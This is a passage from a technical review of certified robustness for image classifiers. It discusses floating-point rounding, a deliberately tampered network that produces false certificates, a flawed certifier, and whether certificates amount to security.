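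The danger from floating-point arithmetic appears to be small for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier for the L2 norm on three ordinary image classifiers. He found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and his search found none for any test image at the standard radii (0.141, or 36/255, for CIFAR-10). He then modified the CIFAR-10 network by adding very large internal constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 370 of its certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

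Murray also developed certificates that allow for rounding. On CIFAR-10, they lowered certified accuracy from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent for a network running in 32-bit arithmetic. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a more precise run raised it to 27.52 per cent, and running the network in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the loss. The drop arises because a guaranteed limit on the rounding error has to be pessimistic, so it doesn't mean that half of the original certificates were false.

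Murray leaves L-infinity certificates to future work, but a rough estimate suggests that rounding matters little for the record SortNet. Without dropout, its neurons essentially compute L-infinity distances. Each rounds when it subtracts a weight and again when it adds the bias, but absolute values and maxima are exact. Later layers cannot amplify an error, because each is 1-Lipschitz. If the values are around 1, twelve roundings over six layers add up to an error of less than a millionth, compared with a required margin of about 0.063. Very large weights would invalidate this estimate, so it applies only to a model from a trusted source.

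Programming errors can undermine certificates more than rounding errors do. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo certifier. In one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius within which adversarial examples were common. One flaw was that the software underestimated the Lipschitz constant, which made the certified radii too large. SortNet avoids this flaw because its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design.

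### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". They mainly argue that a certificate does not show whether the answer is right or whether someone has already tampered with the image. An attacker who changes an image by more than 8/255 can move it so far into the wrong class that the network certifies the wrong answer.

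They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where there are no adversarial examples to find. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but argue that the way researchers present certificates may still mislead people, especially those without technical training. This is a good argument for stating the norm, the radius and the share of wrong answers alongside any certificate, but a weaker argument against using certificates at all. They go too far when they suggest that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. If the attacker is limited to 8/255, a certificate proves that the attack did not change the answer, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the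 paper.

The main argument for certificates, which Altstidl and colleagues share, is that they hold against attacks nobody has invented yet. A certificate also applies to an individual image, whereas attack-tested accuracy is an average over a test set.

At 8/255, this protection greatly reduces accuracy. A new attack would have to defeat the leading adversarially trained network on another 3,193 test images before the network's accuracy under attack fell to SortNet's certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network is therefore the better choice for most purposes, even if attacks improve substantially. SortNet's certificates are useful mainly where the attacker can make only small pixel changes, an undetected change of answer would be very harmful, and a person can check both the uncertified answers and the many certified answers that are wrong.
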